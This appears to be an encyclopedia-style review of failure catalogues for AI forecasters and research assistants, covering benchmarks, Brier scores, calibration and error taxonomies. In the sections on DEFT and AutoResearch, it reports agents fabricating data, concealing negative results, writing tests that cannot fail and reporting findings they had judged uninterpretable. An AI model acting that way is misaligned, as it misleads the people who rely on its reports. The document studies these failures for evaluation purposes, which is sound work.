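# Catalogues of failure modes in AI forecasters and research assistants, and their use as regression tests

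## AI forecasters, research assistants and the idea of a failure catalogue

A failure catalogue lists the errors that an AI system makes repeatedly, what triggers each one and how to measure it. Researchers have documented such errors in two kinds of system built on language models, the text-generating programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. An AI forecaster is a language model, usually with search tools, that gives probabilities for future events. A research assistant is a language-model system that searches, reads and writes a report with citations; companies usually sell it as a "deep research agent". Developers replace the underlying models every few months, and with each new model old errors can disappear or persist and new ones can appear. Anyone who relied on the previous version then has to check for both old and new errors.

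### From a question to a probability or a report

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) introduces FABench, a set of 287 forecasting questions. A question about the British economy shows how a forecaster works. The model must predict whether the first official estimate of UK growth in the second quarter of 2026 will exceed the 0.6% that the Office for National Statistics first published for the first quarter. The forecast date is 1 July 2026, after the quarter has ended but six weeks before the estimate is published. The model receives the question and a rule naming the 13 August release as the source that settles it. It writes a search query, gets back a list of documents with an excerpt from each, opens those that look useful, and searches again if something is missing. Monthly output figures, business surveys and economists' own forecasts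 would all be relevant. FABench allows up to 100 such steps, after which the model must give its forecast as a single probability between 0 and 1, such as 0.3.

Models differ widely in how much they search and read. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 opened less than one page per question on average, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which anyone can download, read the most pages and gained the most accuracy from searching. Specialist firms build longer procedures around the same models. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's post *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026), the system of one such firm, Cassi AI, breaks a question into sub-questions, retrieves recent material and filters it for relevance. Several models then make forecasts, and another model weighs their reasoning and sets the final number. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock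 Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with another firm, Preseen, describes its system reading Amharic election results in PDF files from Ethiopia's election board and following Vatican newsletters for a question about the Pope's travels.

If asked why British growth changed in the spring of 2026, a research assistant would search and read, as a forecaster does, but it would then write several pages in which most claims carry a reference. A statistical release can't show whether such a report is right. A reader has to check each claim against its reference, and errors can go unnoticed until someone does.

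### The Brier score

Forecasts are easier to mark. The usual measure is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities *p* and the outcomes *y*, where *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

BS = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.8 to an event that happens and 0.3 to one that does not. The squared differences between forecast and outcome are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, and the Brier score is their mean, 0.065. Lower scores are better. Perfect forecasts score 0, and a forecaster who answers 0.5 to everything scores 0.25.

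Forecasters get their best (lowest) expected Brier score by reporting the probability they believe. If an event has a true probability *q* and the forecaster states *p*, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is zero only when *p* equals *q*. The second term comes from the randomness of the event and remains even for an ideal forecaster. A single Brier score combines calibration (whether events given 70% happen about 70% of the time) with resolution (how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that do not).

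Some leaderboards convert the Brier score (BS) into a Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √BS), on which higher is better. Always answering 0.5 scores 50, and the two forecasts above score 74.5.

### Training cutoff, pastcasting and harness

A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. Developers do not always publish it, and asking the model is unreliable. FutureSearch (2026), a company that builds forecasting systems, measured the cutoffs of three models by asking them about events with known dates and requiring them to answer "unknown" rather than guess. When asked directly for their cutoffs, two of the three gave dates that were months off. The cutoff is also gradual. Claude Opus 5 has a cutoff of May 2026, but it answered none of five multiple-choice questions about that month correctly, including one about the winner of the Kentucky Derby, and its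 usable knowledge faded around March.

Pastcasting means forecasting events that have already resolved, using only material available before they resolved. Forecasts can be scored immediately, whereas scoring in a live tournament takes weeks or months. The method works only if the forecast date falls after the model's cutoff and the search tool reveals nothing from after the forecast date. The second condition is hard to meet. Wang and colleagues point out that the search tool in an earlier FutureSearch benchmark ordered its results by their rank in a live Google search, so pages made prominent by later events could rise to the top. Their tool combines pages archived before the forecast date with live pages that a second model screens for later information. The screener withheld 16% of about 302,000 pages.

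The harness is the prompt, tools, search system and settings that a model runs with. Its effect can be large. In FABench, Kimi K3 scored 51.4 on the Brier Index without search and 57.2 with it, which moved it from near the bottom of the field into the leading group. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects benchmark results, therefore lists the same model twice when it has run in two harnesses.

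### How accurate the systems are now

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events. Some questions come from prediction markets, and others are generated from databases of economic, conflict and similar data. In July 2026 the institute reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records. If the leading system, from Cassi AI, and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 41% of the time. However, the superforecasters last gave predictions in 2024. The institute uses a statistical extrapolation to cover the time since then, and concedes that it grows less reliable with time.

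Metaculus, a forecasting platform, provides stronger evidence on this point because people and bots answer the same questions there in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question. One point means roughly one per cent more probability, in relative terms, on what actually happened, and a gap of 0.26 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals had led by 20 points. The best individual people still have an edge, since professionals took the top four places. The result also depends heavily on which bots are included, as a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points. In the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest, an AI won for the first time in September 2026 and other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan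 Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

The third main benchmark, Bench to the Future 3 (BTF-3), has 2,386 pastcasting questions, all asked as of late April or May 2026. Its combined score extends the Brier scale to numeric questions, and lower is better. FutureSearch reports scores of 0.116 for its own system, 0.120 for Claude Opus 5, 0.135 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at a low effort setting and 0.149 for the downloadable GLM-5.3. FutureSearch also runs the benchmark, which would be a reason for suspicion if its system had not also finished second in Metaculus's summer bot tournament.

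Such figures do not carry over from one set of questions to another. GPT-6 Astra's Brier score on the yes-or-no questions of BTF-3 is 0.137. On FABench, which has different questions and a different harness, its result converts to about 0.173. That was the best result of the eight models with search, but the squared error was only about 31% lower than from always answering 0.5. With or without search, the models did worse on average than that constant answer on about a quarter of FABench's questions. But on the 54 questions that matched a contract on the prediction market Polymarket, the leading models were about as accurate as the market price.

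Less is known about questions like "if we adopt this policy, what happens?", which decision-makers often have. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post of November 2026, describes a test by the Forecasting Research Institute about a year earlier, in which the models of the time did significantly worse on such conditional questions. The experts consulted for the post thought that AI forecasters still trailed top superforecasters on these questions. Research assistants score lower still. On Deep Research Bench, FutureSearch's set of 169 web research tasks with carefully prepared answers, the best score in June 2026 was 0.553.

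### What counts as a failure mode

All of these are averages, and a forecaster can match the best people on average while making the same error whenever a certain kind of question comes up. A failure mode is an error that recurs under describable conditions and in a describable direction. Three other things can be mistaken for one.

In one FABench trace, a model applied one coin's production timeline to another coin. This is a single mistake, but Wang and colleagues suggest that it reflects a pattern in which models match evidence to a question by topic and overlook whether it concerns the exact event. They also found that several models trusted a launch window relayed on social media over a newer official statement. This second pattern is a good candidate for a catalogue because it has a trigger (a specific rumour alongside a vaguer official source) and a direction (towards the rumour).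 However, the evidence comes from only a few traced questions, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

Lack of knowledge also differs from a failure mode. A model that cannot name the winner of the 2026 Derby is missing a fact that it could find with a search. It has a failure mode if it confidently names a winner whenever it is asked about a race held after its training cutoff.

A catalogue of failures can also include good forecasts that happened to score badly. If an event has a 20% chance, a forecaster who says 20% gets a Brier score of 0.04 the four times in five it doesn't happen and 0.64 the one time it does. The average is 0.16, and no other forecast would do better in the long run. Someone who collects only the 0.64s will wrongly conclude that the forecaster is incompetent. FABench may contain an example. Wang and colleagues count among the recurring failures a case in which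 models followed published box-office forecasts that overestimated a film's opening, and treated the few dissenting forecasts as remote possibilities. One film isn't enough to establish a recurring failure. That would take many openings, with the consensus too high more often than the models had allowed for.

### A catalogue entry

A usable entry therefore needs a name for the error, its trigger, an example, a probe, a metric and a reference level. The probe is a fixed set of inputs and a scoring rule, used to elicit and measure the error. The entry below is for a fabricated citation, and its quantities are invented for illustration.

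| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Name | Fabricated citation: a reference or web address to a source that does not exist |
| Trigger | A request for a fully referenced report on a narrow subject about which little has appeared in print |
| Example | The report rests a claim on a journal article with plausible authors, title and year; the journal never published it |
| Probe | 100 fixed requests of this kind, all in one harness; a checker looks up every reference in library databases and web archives, then searches by hand for any still missing |
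| Metric | Non-existent references as a share of all references, with the number of references per report beside it |
| Reference level | The share for the version now in use, on the same requests: for instance 12 of 2,000, or 0.6% |

The metric needs its second half because a model that cites nothing would otherwise get a perfect score. Searching by hand helps prevent real but obscure sources from being counted as fabricated when databases don't include them. An unsupported citation, which refers to a real source that does not say what the report cites it for, needs a separate entry because checking whether the source exists will not catch it.

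### The regression test

The last row of the table comes from a practice in software engineering. When programmers fix a fault, they also write a small test that reproduces it and run that test on every later version of the program, so that they learn of the fault's return before users do. Engineers call such a return a regression. For language models, a regression means that a new version does worse than an earlier one on something the earlier one did acceptably, and a regression test is a probe with a reference level, run on each new version. There is some reason to think that models need such tests. On Deep Research Bench, Claude Opus 4.8 at high effort scored 0.502, while the older Opus 4.6 had scored 0.553, although FutureSearch gives no margins of error for these figures and part of the drop may be chance. The analogy with software is imperfect because a language model can answer the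 same prompt differently twice, and a test has to allow for that.

Can a catalogue of known errors become a set of tests to run on every new model within days of its release? If a model passes them all, how strong is the evidence that it can be trusted with analysis that a government or company will act on?

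## How failure modes are identified and classified

Researchers usually build a failure catalogue by collecting many forecasts or reports, picking out the poor ones and trying to work out what went wrong in each. They then group the explanations into categories and check whether someone else would sort the same errors in the same way. Mistakes can enter at every step. A forecast may score poorly because of bad luck, an explanation may depend on hindsight, and two people may classify the same error differently.

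### An audit of 130 poor forecasts

*Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) followed these steps with Bench to the Future 2 (BTF-2), the predecessor of BTF-3. BTF-2 has 1,417 pastcasting questions from October 2025 that resolved by the end of that year. The researchers saved about 10,000 web pages for each question, and the forecasters can search only those pages. This keeps out later news and allows a second run on exactly the same material.

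The audit covered Claude Opus 4.6, which had search and page-reading tools and a short prompt with no advice on how to forecast. It was the most accurate of four such agents, with a Brier score of 0.131. The researchers also built a stronger forecaster by averaging several runs, supplying forecasts on related questions, adjusting the probabilities in line with past results and correcting for biases in the written reasoning. On the 1,367 questions that all the systems completed, it scored 0.119, compared with 0.130 for Opus 4.6.

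The team then selected 130 poor forecasts by Opus 4.6. About half were the worst 5% by Brier score, and the rest were the 5% on which Opus did worst relative to the stronger forecaster. Expert human forecasters examined these for significant errors of judgement, meaning errors an expert would be unlikely to make. The team also ran the agent again and kept only the cases where both runs made the same error.

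The experts found significant reasoning errors in 24 of the 130 forecasts and thought most of the others were of high quality. So even among forecasts picked for their bad results, fewer than one in five contained an error worth cataloguing. Liptay and colleagues sort the errors into five categories. Three concern the way the agent arrives at a probability:

- It considers the most extreme version of an outcome, shows why that is unlikely, and marks down milder versions as well.
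- It sticks too closely to a base rate (the past frequency of similar events) after something has disrupted the process behind it.
- It produces a very good forecast and then falls back on a more conservative number.

The other two concern people and institutions:

- It misjudges when political or business leaders will do what they have said they will do.
- It fails to understand the main incentives those leaders face.

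The researchers do not give the number of errors in each category, so some categories could rest on only a few cases. They also do not report how often the experts agreed. All five authors work at FutureSearch, whose forecasting business gives it an interest in showing that a specially built forecaster beats general-purpose models. They declare no competing interests.

### Hindsight bias

People tend to see an outcome as more predictable once they know it. An expert who knows that a strike never took place can easily find signs that the forecaster should have noticed. Comparing the forecaster with the stronger one reduces this problem because the stronger system wrote its reasoning before it could know the answer. If it gave a much better forecast from the same saved pages, the reasons for that forecast were available in advance.

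The outcome still determines which disagreements the experts examine. Suppose that an event has a true probability of 50%, and that Opus gives it 70% and the stronger forecaster 30%. The experts see Opus's reasoning only if the event doesn't happen, because only then does Opus have the worse score, even though the two forecasts were equally far from the true probability. The stronger forecaster's lead across the whole benchmark makes it more likely that a large gap reflects a real error, but on any one question it may have been lucky. Liptay and colleagues concede that its lead may partly come from overfitting, or tuning it too closely to these questions.

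The rerun addresses the fact that the same agent can reach different answers on different days. Liptay and colleagues ran Opus 4.6 eight times on each of 200 difficult questions. On 38% of them, some runs were on the right side of 50% and others were not, so an error seen once may not recur. Even an error that recurs may not be a failure of reasoning. On 45% of the questions, none of the eight runs was on the right side, and the researchers could not tell whether the saved pages lacked a crucial fact, the question was too hard, or something unlikely had happened.

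The researchers also had Gemini 3.1 Pro read the reasoning behind every forecast, whatever its result, and rank ten habits of good human forecasters by how prominent each was. Asking why the forecast might turn out wrong was among the top three in 38% of the stronger forecaster's explanations, but in only 9.5% of Opus 4.6's. This suggests a weakness in Opus, but it is weak evidence for a catalogue entry because the researchers had given the stronger forecaster a set structure for its explanations and Opus had none.

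### Three errors examined

The clearest example of the category about extreme outcomes comes from FutureSearch's *Agents sometimes catastrophize*, a blog post that accompanies the audit. In October 2025, Opus 4.6 estimated a 15% chance of at least one confirmed US drone strike or airstrike inside Venezuela by the end of the year. Its reasons included Venezuela's Russian-supplied air defences, the war powers of Congress, opposition in the region and analysts' view that the United States had too few troops nearby for a full-scale invasion. These points were correct, but they mostly counted against a large attack, and the question required only one strike of any size. On 24 December, a CIA drone hit an empty dock and caused no casualties, so the question resolved as "yes".

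The bad score alone does not show a reasoning error. The post's author accepts that the strike was surprising, and the agent had considered a covert CIA operation but assumed it would not involve an air strike. The mismatch between the question and the agent's reasoning is better evidence, because a reader can notice it without knowing the outcome.

In another case of this mismatch, Opus gave a 7% chance that international nuclear inspectors would visit any Iranian facility other than the Bushehr power plant in the last quarter of 2025. It focused on the diplomatic dispute over the bombed enrichment sites, although a visit to any of about thirteen undamaged facilities would have counted. Inspectors had been visiting some of these since August. The error therefore has a trigger (a question that counts every version of an event, however mild) and a direction (a probability that is too low).

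In the Nigerian case, the agent mistook a threat for a commitment. The country's university lecturers' union began a two-week warning strike on 13 October 2025. The question was whether the union would declare another national strike, starting between 15 October and 31 December and lasting at least seven days. Opus 4.6 gave a probability of 72%, and 75% on the rerun. It relied on the union's announced plan to move from a warning strike to an indefinite one, and on the union president's statement that the next phase "will be total and there will be no going back". At the same press conference, he said the union would meet after the warning strike to decide when to begin an indefinite one. The agent recorded the meeting in its notes but left this condition out of its final reasoning.

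The stronger forecaster gave 30%. It cited progress on five of the union's seven demands, the weeks of grace the union usually gives the government after suspending a warning strike, and the universities' Christmas closure. The union suspended its strike on 22 October and signed an agreement with the government in December without striking again.

The evidence of an error is stronger here than in the Venezuelan case, because the agent had the relevant condition but lost it, and another forecaster drew the better conclusion in advance. The error's category is less clear. Opus also argued that most of the union's recent warning strikes had led to indefinite ones, including one of about eight months in 2022, so an expert could reasonably blame excessive reliance on a base rate instead.

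It can also be hard to tell whether two runs made the same error. Opus gave a 30% chance in its first run, and 35% in its second, that Brazil's lower house would pass a long-delayed bill on recycling and reuse by the end of 2025. The house passed it on 29 October. Brazil was about to host the COP30 climate summit, which gave the government a reason to hurry. In the first run, none of the agent's 17 searches mentioned the summit or the climate. In the second, it came across the summit but gave it little weight. Liptay and colleagues treat the case as one failure to understand incentives, although only the second run had found out about the summit.

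### A model's explanation of 100 bad forecasts

That distinction is central to the classification in *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (Jajal, Mucha and colleagues, 2026). Merger arbitrage means buying a company's shares after another company announces a takeover of it, hoping to profit when the deal closes. In the paper's system, twelve research agents each gather one kind of information, such as regulatory risks or the main shareholders. A GPT-4o model further trained on past deals then turns their notes into probabilities. On 404 later deals, these were more accurate than the probabilities implied by share prices.

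The researchers then took the 100 forecasts with the largest squared errors and had another model, GPT-5, assign one main cause to each.

| Main cause | Forecasts |
|---|---|
| Missing, outdated or incorrect information in the notes | 60 |
| Important information in the notes given too little weight | 20 |
| Right risks identified, wrong probability given | 17 |
| Outside shock that nobody could have anticipated | 3 |
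| Hallucination: a false fact that was not in the notes | 0 |

The system gave one failed deal a 98% chance of success because the notes left out the terms of the offer, including a requirement that holders of two-thirds of the shares accept it. It gave only 20% to a deal that went through, after reading about an earlier bid, which had lapsed in 2019, instead of the current one.

These results seem to conflict with the BTF-2 audit, in which the experts blamed reasoning. This is partly because Jajal and colleagues had switched off web search to keep out later information, and they expect search would fill some of the gaps. The figure of 60 therefore depends on the harness as much as on the model.

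The available categories also affect how errors are classified. The BTF-2 experts could decide that a poor forecast contained no significant error, and usually did. GPT-5 had no such category apart from unforeseeable shocks, but even a good forecaster's worst scores will include some sound forecasts that were unlucky. GPT-5 had to assign a cause to every case, using information that showed the forecast had turned out badly. Under those conditions, a missing fact that would have changed the answer is easy to find. The researchers report no human check of GPT-5's labels. The test set also contains 1,115 forecasts for the 404 deals, so a single poorly documented deal could supply several of the 100 errors.

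### Taxonomies for research assistants

Most research reports can't be checked against an outcome to find the worst ones, so researchers have read large numbers of reports and derived categories of failure from what they found, an approach social scientists call grounded theory. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to build the Deep Research Failure Taxonomy (DEFT) from about 1,000 reports.

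Five language models from different companies first read the cases. For each case, a model analysed the failure in writing, then named and briefly described the problem or reused a name already on the list. A few categories from earlier research served as examples. Software picked out names with similar meanings for a model to merge, and the researchers dropped the rare ones, leaving 51 names. Three experts then labelled samples of the cases in three rounds, with about five hours of discussion after each, and the researchers settled on 14 categories. When they applied these to 36 cases from two research assistants not used to develop the categories, they found no new categories.

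The 14 categories fall into three groups: reasoning (28% of recorded failures), retrieval (33%) and generation, which means writing the report (39%). Six categories account for about three-quarters of the failures.

| DEFT category | Group | Share of failures | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic content fabrication | Generation | 19.0% | Invents plausible methods, data or cases that make the report look rigorous |
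| Insufficient external information acquisition | Retrieval | 16.3% | Relies on what the model already knows instead of searching |
| Lack of analytical depth | Reasoning | 11.1% | Stays on the surface of a complex problem |
| Content specification deviation | Generation | 10.7% | Uses the wrong style, tone or format |
| Failure to understand requirements | Reasoning | 10.6% | Answers something other than what the user wanted |
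| Verification mechanism failure | Retrieval | 8.7% | Does not check sources or compare data before writing |

The percentages are shares of all failures, so the first row does not mean that 19% of reports contained fabrications. The reports came from 2025 systems, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research, and the proportions may have changed since. "Strategic" is a poor name for a category, because a reader can see that a method is invented but not why the model invented it.

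DEFT mainly covers failures in written reports. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that also write code and run experiments. They gave the agents 100 tasks, most from recent scientific papers. Each task included the existing knowledge and the unsolved problem but not the published answer. Eight combinations of model and harness attempted every task, for a total of 800 runs. Experts examined complete runs, including the code, data and logs, and grouped the failures they saw into 45 patterns. A language-model agent with access to the same files then checked all 800 runs for these patterns and recorded 12,712 matches, or about 16 per run.

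Fei and colleagues classify each pattern by the stage of research at which it appears and by its underlying cause. There are four causes:

- **Integrity and alignment** (33.5% of hits) includes exaggerated findings, concealed negative results and tests that could not have failed.
- **Grounding and faithfulness** (31.0%) covers claims that do not match the agent's own code, data or sources.
- **Cognitive depth and adaptability** (27.6%) covers shallow searches, failure to change a bad plan and failure to act on problems found in review.
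- **Engineering robustness** (7.9%) consists of crashes, broken files and similar faults.

In the most common pattern, which occurred in 82.5% of runs, an agent found a serious flaw in its own work and delivered the work without correcting it. In one run, an agent tested whether a simple model could forecast a building's heating and cooling needs better than a neural network. The neural network had barely learned anything, and the agent wrote in its review that the main finding was "uninterpretable". The agent still reported in its abstract that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower.

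Fei and colleagues trace most of the patterns to one missing ability, checking one's work and changing course. They attribute this to the models rather than the harnesses because the same patterns occurred in all eight combinations of model and harness. But their experiment cannot separate the two, because no model ran in more than one harness. Six ran only in Claude Code, one only in Codex and one only in Gemini CLI. The patterns might instead occur because all three harnesses lack a step that forces an agent to correct the problems its review finds.

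### Agreement between labellers

If two people can't agree on whether an error belongs in a category, a change in its count from one model to the next may come from the labelling. Simple percentage agreement is a poor measure of this. When a pattern is rare, two labellers who nearly always answer "absent" will agree most of the time without having noticed anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for such chance agreement:

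κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Fei and colleagues had three experts label 50 runs, discuss their differences and revise the categories. After five rounds, kappa reached 0.85. This is high, but the experts had worked out the definitions together, and a newcomer with only the written definitions might agree with them less.

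The researchers then compared language models with the experts on those 50 runs. A model that read only the transcript, in a single call, made the same decision as the experts 84.6% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.53. An agent that could open the files and run the code reached 92.1% and a kappa of 0.75. Access to the files helps because many of these errors are contradictions between the report and the code. Still, the experts did not confirm about 15% of the agent's hits. At that rate, roughly 1,900 of the 12,712 hits would be false. The agent also missed about 19% of the experts' hits.

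These averages can hide large differences between patterns. Fei and colleagues do not report agreement for individual patterns, and they have less confidence in all those under cognitive depth, including the uncorrected flaws found in 82.5% of runs. For DEFT, Zhang and colleagues compared human labels with those of Gemini 2.5 Flash using Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance. The averages were 0.82 and 0.85 for two research assistants, but they refer to the three broad groups, not the 14 categories. A regression test would need reliable labels for individual categories, because "generation" includes both fabrication and poor formatting, and a developer has to know whether fabrication increased.

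Some researchers test whether a model can diagnose errors by planting one in a run and asking the model to find it. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) shows that this test can be misleading because planted errors can leave recognisable traces. In 311 runs of an agent that plays text games, GPT-4.1 found the planted error 58.8% of the time, while a simple program that examined the words of each step separately found it every time. In a separate benchmark that mixes planted and natural errors, the same kind of program and GPT-4.1 both scored 50.3% overall, but on natural errors alone the program scored 20.0% and GPT-4.1 scored 54.5%. A model meant to label real failures therefore needs to be tested on real failures.

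### Overlapping categories

Labellers can also disagree because an error fits two categories. In one DEFT example, Perplexity Deep Research had to review twenty years of work on corrosion inhibitors using data from bibliographic databases. It could not get the data, but it kept to its original plan and filled the chapters with material of its own. Zhang and colleagues use this to illustrate "rigid planning strategy", but it also fits their definition of fabrication. They find that certain categories, such as poor retrieval and fabrication, tend to occur together, and conclude that one leads to the other. Overlapping definitions may partly explain the correlation.

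Fei and colleagues allow several labels for one run, which avoids forcing a choice between them. The heating and cooling study illustrates their pattern for acknowledging contrary evidence and then ignoring it, but it also matches their pattern for finding flaws in review and not fixing them. One decision can thus produce two hits, so their total of 12,712 hits overstates the number of separate errors. Jajal and colleagues allowed only one cause for each forecast, so their count for any cause depends on which others GPT-5 could choose. Developers can compare versions under either rule if they keep the rule, the definitions and the labeller the same.

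### How the sample affects the counts

Fabrication is the largest category in DEFT, while GPT-5 found no hallucinations among the 100 merger forecasts. Both results could be right, because the tasks differed. The merger system gave probabilities based on notes supplied to it, whereas the DEFT assistants wrote long reports to demanding specifications. One task required at least 6,000 words and 30 references from peer-reviewed journals. An assistant that cannot find 30 suitable articles has to fall short or make something up, so a set of such tasks will probably produce more fabrication than a set of short questions. The mix of errors found in BTF-2 may also depend on its questions, which are mostly about geopolitics, policy and the economy. Liptay and colleagues acknowledge that this may be why misjudged incentives are so prominent.

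Starting from bad results also leaves out errors that happened to do no harm, which can go unnoticed until conditions change. Liptay and colleagues note that their audit neglected forecasts that were right for the wrong reason. Fei and colleagues examined every run regardless of its result and found that in 43.8% of them an agent reached its target through a hidden bug, leaked data or luck.

For the same reason, the 24 errors in the BTF-2 audit do not give an error rate. Dividing by 130 gives the share among forecasts selected for poor results, and dividing by 1,417 would be correct only if the forecasts nobody examined had no errors. In the Venezuelan and Iranian cases, the event happened after Opus 4.6 had given it a low probability. Measuring how often the agent makes this error would require a new set of questions that count any version of an event, chosen without regard to their answers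 so that the set also includes questions where nothing happened.

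## Overconfidence and underconfidence

A forecaster is overconfident if its probabilities are too close to 0% or 100%, and underconfident if they are too close to 50%. For example, a forecaster is overconfident if only 75% of the events it rates at 90% occur. Detecting either fault takes a large set of forecasts, because a single outcome, such as the Venezuelan strike to which Opus 4.6 gave a 15% chance, cannot show that a probability was wrong.

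### Calibration and resolution

To measure calibration, researchers sort forecasts into groups by stated probability and compare that probability with how often the events happened. Let group *k* hold nₖ of the N forecasts, with stated probability pₖ, and let oₖ be the share of its events that happened. The share across all N forecasts is ō. The Brier score then splits into three terms:

BS = Σ (nₖ/N)(pₖ − oₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/N)(oₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

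The sum containing pₖ measures calibration. It is zero if events happen exactly as often as forecast, and lower is better. The subtracted sum measures resolution, which some researchers call refinement. It grows as the groups differ more in how often their events happened, and higher is better. The remaining term, ō(1 − ō), depends only on the questions. The split is exact if all forecasts in a group state the same probability, and approximate if a group covers a range such as 80% to 90%.

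Expected calibration error (ECE) uses the same groups but averages the plain gaps instead of the squared ones:

ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) |pₖ − oₖ|

If a forecaster gives each of 100 events a 90% chance and 75 of them happen, those 75 each contribute (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and the other 25 each contribute (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, so the Brier score is (0.75 + 20.25)/100 = 0.21. The same score can be calculated as the calibration term minus resolution plus the uncertainty term. The calibration term is (0.9 − 0.75)² = 0.0225, resolution is zero because there is only one group of forecasts, and the uncertainty term is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, which gives 0.21. The ECE is 0.9 − 0.75 = 0.15.

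If 75 of 100 events happen, a forecaster that says 75% every time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.1875. To do better, it would have to give higher probabilities to the events that are more likely to happen. Suppose it gives 95% to 60 of them, of which 57 happen, and 45% to the other 40, of which 18 happen. Its calibration is still perfect, its resolution rises from 0 to 0.06, and its Brier score falls to 0.1275.

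Neither calibration measure shows whether a forecaster is overconfident or underconfident. To find out, researchers subtract accuracy from average confidence, counting a 20% forecast as 80% confidence in "no". Chance also inflates the ECE in small samples. With 300 questions spread evenly over ten groups, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of about 0.06 on average, because the 30 events in each group rarely happen at exactly the forecast rate.

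### Ranges and prose

Some forecasts give a range instead of a single probability. If a forecaster is 80% sure of each range it gives for next year's inflation in various countries, about 80% of the ranges should contain the true figure. When fewer do because the ranges are too narrow, psychologists call this overprecision. Moore (2026), in *Overconfidence in people and LLMs*, plans to measure it by asking people and language models for whole distributions and comparing their spread with the spread of the true distributions.

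A research assistant often gives no numbers, so readers have to judge its confidence from its tone. Chatbots do not add wording about uncertainty by default (UC Irvine, 2025). *What large language models know and what people think they know*, by Steyvers and colleagues, reports that people who read a model's standard explanations overestimated how often its answers were right. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. This overestimate shrank when the researchers adjusted the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence. A test of tone would therefore need readers to estimate how likely each claim is to be true, so that a developer could compare their estimates with the share of claims that are correct.

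### A well-calibrated forecaster that knows little

Liptay and colleagues report calibration and resolution for the four agents that did their own research on BTF-2.

| Agent | Brier score (lower is better) | Calibration term (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.005 | 0.073 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.012 | 0.067 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.010 | 0.057 |
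| Grok 4.20 | 0.165 | 0.003 | 0.039 |

The square root of the Brier score's calibration term gives a typical gap between stated probability and actual frequency. This gap is about 7 percentage points for Opus, 11 for Gemini, 10 for GPT-5.4 and 5 for Grok. These gaps explain little of the difference in accuracy. GPT-5.4's Brier score is 0.020 worse than Opus's, and about 0.016 of that comes from its lower resolution.

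Grok was the best calibrated of the four and the least accurate. Liptay and colleagues compare it to a meteorologist who always gives London's average chance of rain without looking at a radar. A developer who tested only calibration would rank Grok first and Gemini last, although Gemini's forecasts were much more useful. Even a program that answered every BTF-2 question with the overall frequency of "yes" would pass such a test, and its Brier score would be about 0.20.

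Grok's good calibration also depended on the harness. When the researchers replaced its search tools with summaries of research done in advance, its calibration term worsened from 0.003 to 0.020, its resolution improved from 0.039 to 0.056, and its Brier score hardly changed. Perhaps better evidence led it to make bolder forecasts, some of them too bold. A calibration test therefore needs a fixed harness and a second requirement, such as a minimum resolution or a maximum Brier score.

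### KalshiBench

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) reports much larger errors on its benchmark, KalshiBench, which takes its questions from the US prediction market Kalshi. The test used 300 questions that resolved in October and November 2025, 40% of them as "yes". Five models received each question with its resolution rules, answered "yes" or "no", and then stated their confidence, from 0 to 100, that the answer was "yes".

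The expected calibration error ranged from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting. Only Opus had a better Brier score (0.227) than a constant forecast of 40% (0.240). Nel concludes that all five models are overconfident and that extended reasoning worsens calibration.

The paper's data suggest that the largest of these errors are partly an artefact of the scoring. GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave "yes" a probability below 50% only once, so it was probably stating its confidence in whichever answer it had chosen. If so, the scoring treated a confident and correct "no" as a confident and wrong "yes". DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-235B show the same mismatch to a lesser degree. Opus 4.5 shows very little, so its lead in calibration may come partly from following the answer format.

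Comparing average confidence with accuracy is less sensitive to this problem, because it counts 90% as high confidence whichever answer the 90% refers to. GPT-5.2 was 80% confident on average and right 65% of the time, so it was still clearly overconfident. The figures for Opus 4.5 were 74% and 69%. A developer should check that each model's answers and probabilities agree before scoring a calibration probe.

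### Difficulty and type of question

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) is a preregistered study of eleven models from 2024 and 2025. The models answered several sets of questions, mostly about general knowledge, reading and logic. On average they were 88% confident and 79% correct, but they were underconfident on the easiest sets.

To vary difficulty without changing the task, the researchers gave each model a person's sex and an age the person had already reached. The model had to guess the age at death and give the probability that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the true probability, so luck does not affect the score. The stated probability of being within one year averaged 34.2%, when the true figure was 9.6%, and the stated probability of being within 20 years averaged 80.5%, when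 the true figure was 92.0%.

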